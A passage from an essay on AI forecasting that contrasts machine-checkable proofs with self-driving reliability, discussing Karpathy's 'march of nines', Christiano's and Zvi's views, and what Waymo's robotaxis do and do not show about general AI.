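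Proofs and driving also differ in how people can check the work, which probably matters as much as evolution. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a valid proof each time it tries, and a computer reliably rejects the bad ones. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent, and the failures have wasted only electricity. If a car's software makes one decision a second and gets 99.99 per cent of them right, it will make a mistake about every three hours, and nobody can discard the mistake afterwards. A system can therefore be good enough to settle a famous conjecture but far too unreliable to drive.

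This undermines what Brooks said about danger more than what he said about AGI. By his definition, the Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis isn't AGI if it can't learn to drive, so his lower bound still holds. But a system doesn't need to drive to write malicious software or speed up AI research. Christiano gave about a 30 per cent chance that systems with the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts would arrive by July 2033, and thought they would be "enough to end life as we know it one way or the other". Such experts could do most of their work in a data centre, so they could arrive before full self-driving.

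### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, drew a different lesson from cars in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. After a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo around 2014, he thought the technology was close. It wasn't, because a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only the first "nine" of reliability. Reaching 99 per cent takes a second nine and 99.9 per cent a third, and Karpathy said each nine takes the same amount of work. His team got through two or three in five years at Tesla.

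At that pace, each nine takes 20 to 30 months. Tesla's mid-2025 software had to become about 1,500 times more reliable to match human drivers. That is just over three nines, which would take five to eight years, finishing between 2030 and 2033. Tesla began removing its supervisors within a year. Its software may have improved faster than Karpathy's rule implies, but Tesla may also have made up much of the difference by keeping the cars to chosen streets, or removed supervisors before the software matched human drivers.

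The rule also assumes that the long tail thins out quickly, so that each nine requires engineers to handle only a few more kinds of unusual situation. If it thins out slowly, each nine can require handling ten times as many kinds as the one before, and the amount of work stays the same only if engineers become ten times as productive with every nine.

Karpathy expected AI agents to need about a decade before they could work like an employee. Patel objected that failures do less harm in most jobs than on the road, and that language models now supply some of the common sense that car engineers spent years building. He added that software in a data centre has no strict time limit, and that another copy of it costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost of copies, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical, and largely agreed about speed. But he doubted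 how much common sense the models supply without further work, and said that a mistake in ordinary software can expose millions of people's personal data.

Christiano had already answered the reliability point more fully, arguing that driving is unusual even among human jobs because most of it is easy and the important part is not failing in rare moments. Software engineers can test and rethink their code before anybody uses it. His argument seems right for work that is easy to check, but less so for an agent with access to a company's live systems, where a mistake can't be undone by trying again either.

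In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the commentator Zvi objected to Karpathy's assumption of a steady pace. Karpathy reached his estimate of a decade largely by averaging over 15 years in the field, while Zvi argued that AI progress is accelerating, partly because AI now helps to produce it. At least one later event favours Zvi's view. Karpathy said that the coding agents of October 2025, including Claude Code, still felt like elementary-school students, and thirteen months later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

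Zvi's prediction was less accurate for self-driving cars, which he called an exponential that hadn't hit yet. Waymo's weekly rides had grown two and a half times in eight months, and he cited a projection of 1.5 million a week by the end of 2026. In the eight months to October 2026, weekly rides grew by about a quarter, to just over half a million.

Even Karpathy's slower forecast gives Brooks little support on existential risk. Karpathy said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but his estimate of a decade still falls well before 2050. Zvi quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as saying it is strange that "AGI is one decade away" has become the sceptical position.

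### What a working robotaxi shows about AGI

A driverless Waymo ride across San Francisco doesn't show that general AI is nearly here, either. Waymo surveyed those streets beforehand, wrote rules limiting what the car may do, and has human assistants available to advise it. Karpathy suspected that companies had not removed the driver but "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". He admitted that he was guessing about Waymo, and 70 assistants can't be driving 3,000 cars. But to the extent that the service depends on maps, rules and assistants, its success is not evidence of general intelligence in the car.

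It is hard to tell from outside how much each part of Waymo's system contributes. Waymo starts its driving models from Gemini, so some of the cars' ability comes from general AI, but the company has not published results with each part removed. The preparation each new city needs is a rough substitute for those results. Tampa took 11 months. If Waymo could open a city in a few weeks with no survey or local testing, the software would have to supply the knowledge that Waymo now prepares.

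Even that would show only that the software can generalize across roads. It would be a stronger sign of AGI if a model that had never been trained to drive learned in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager does.
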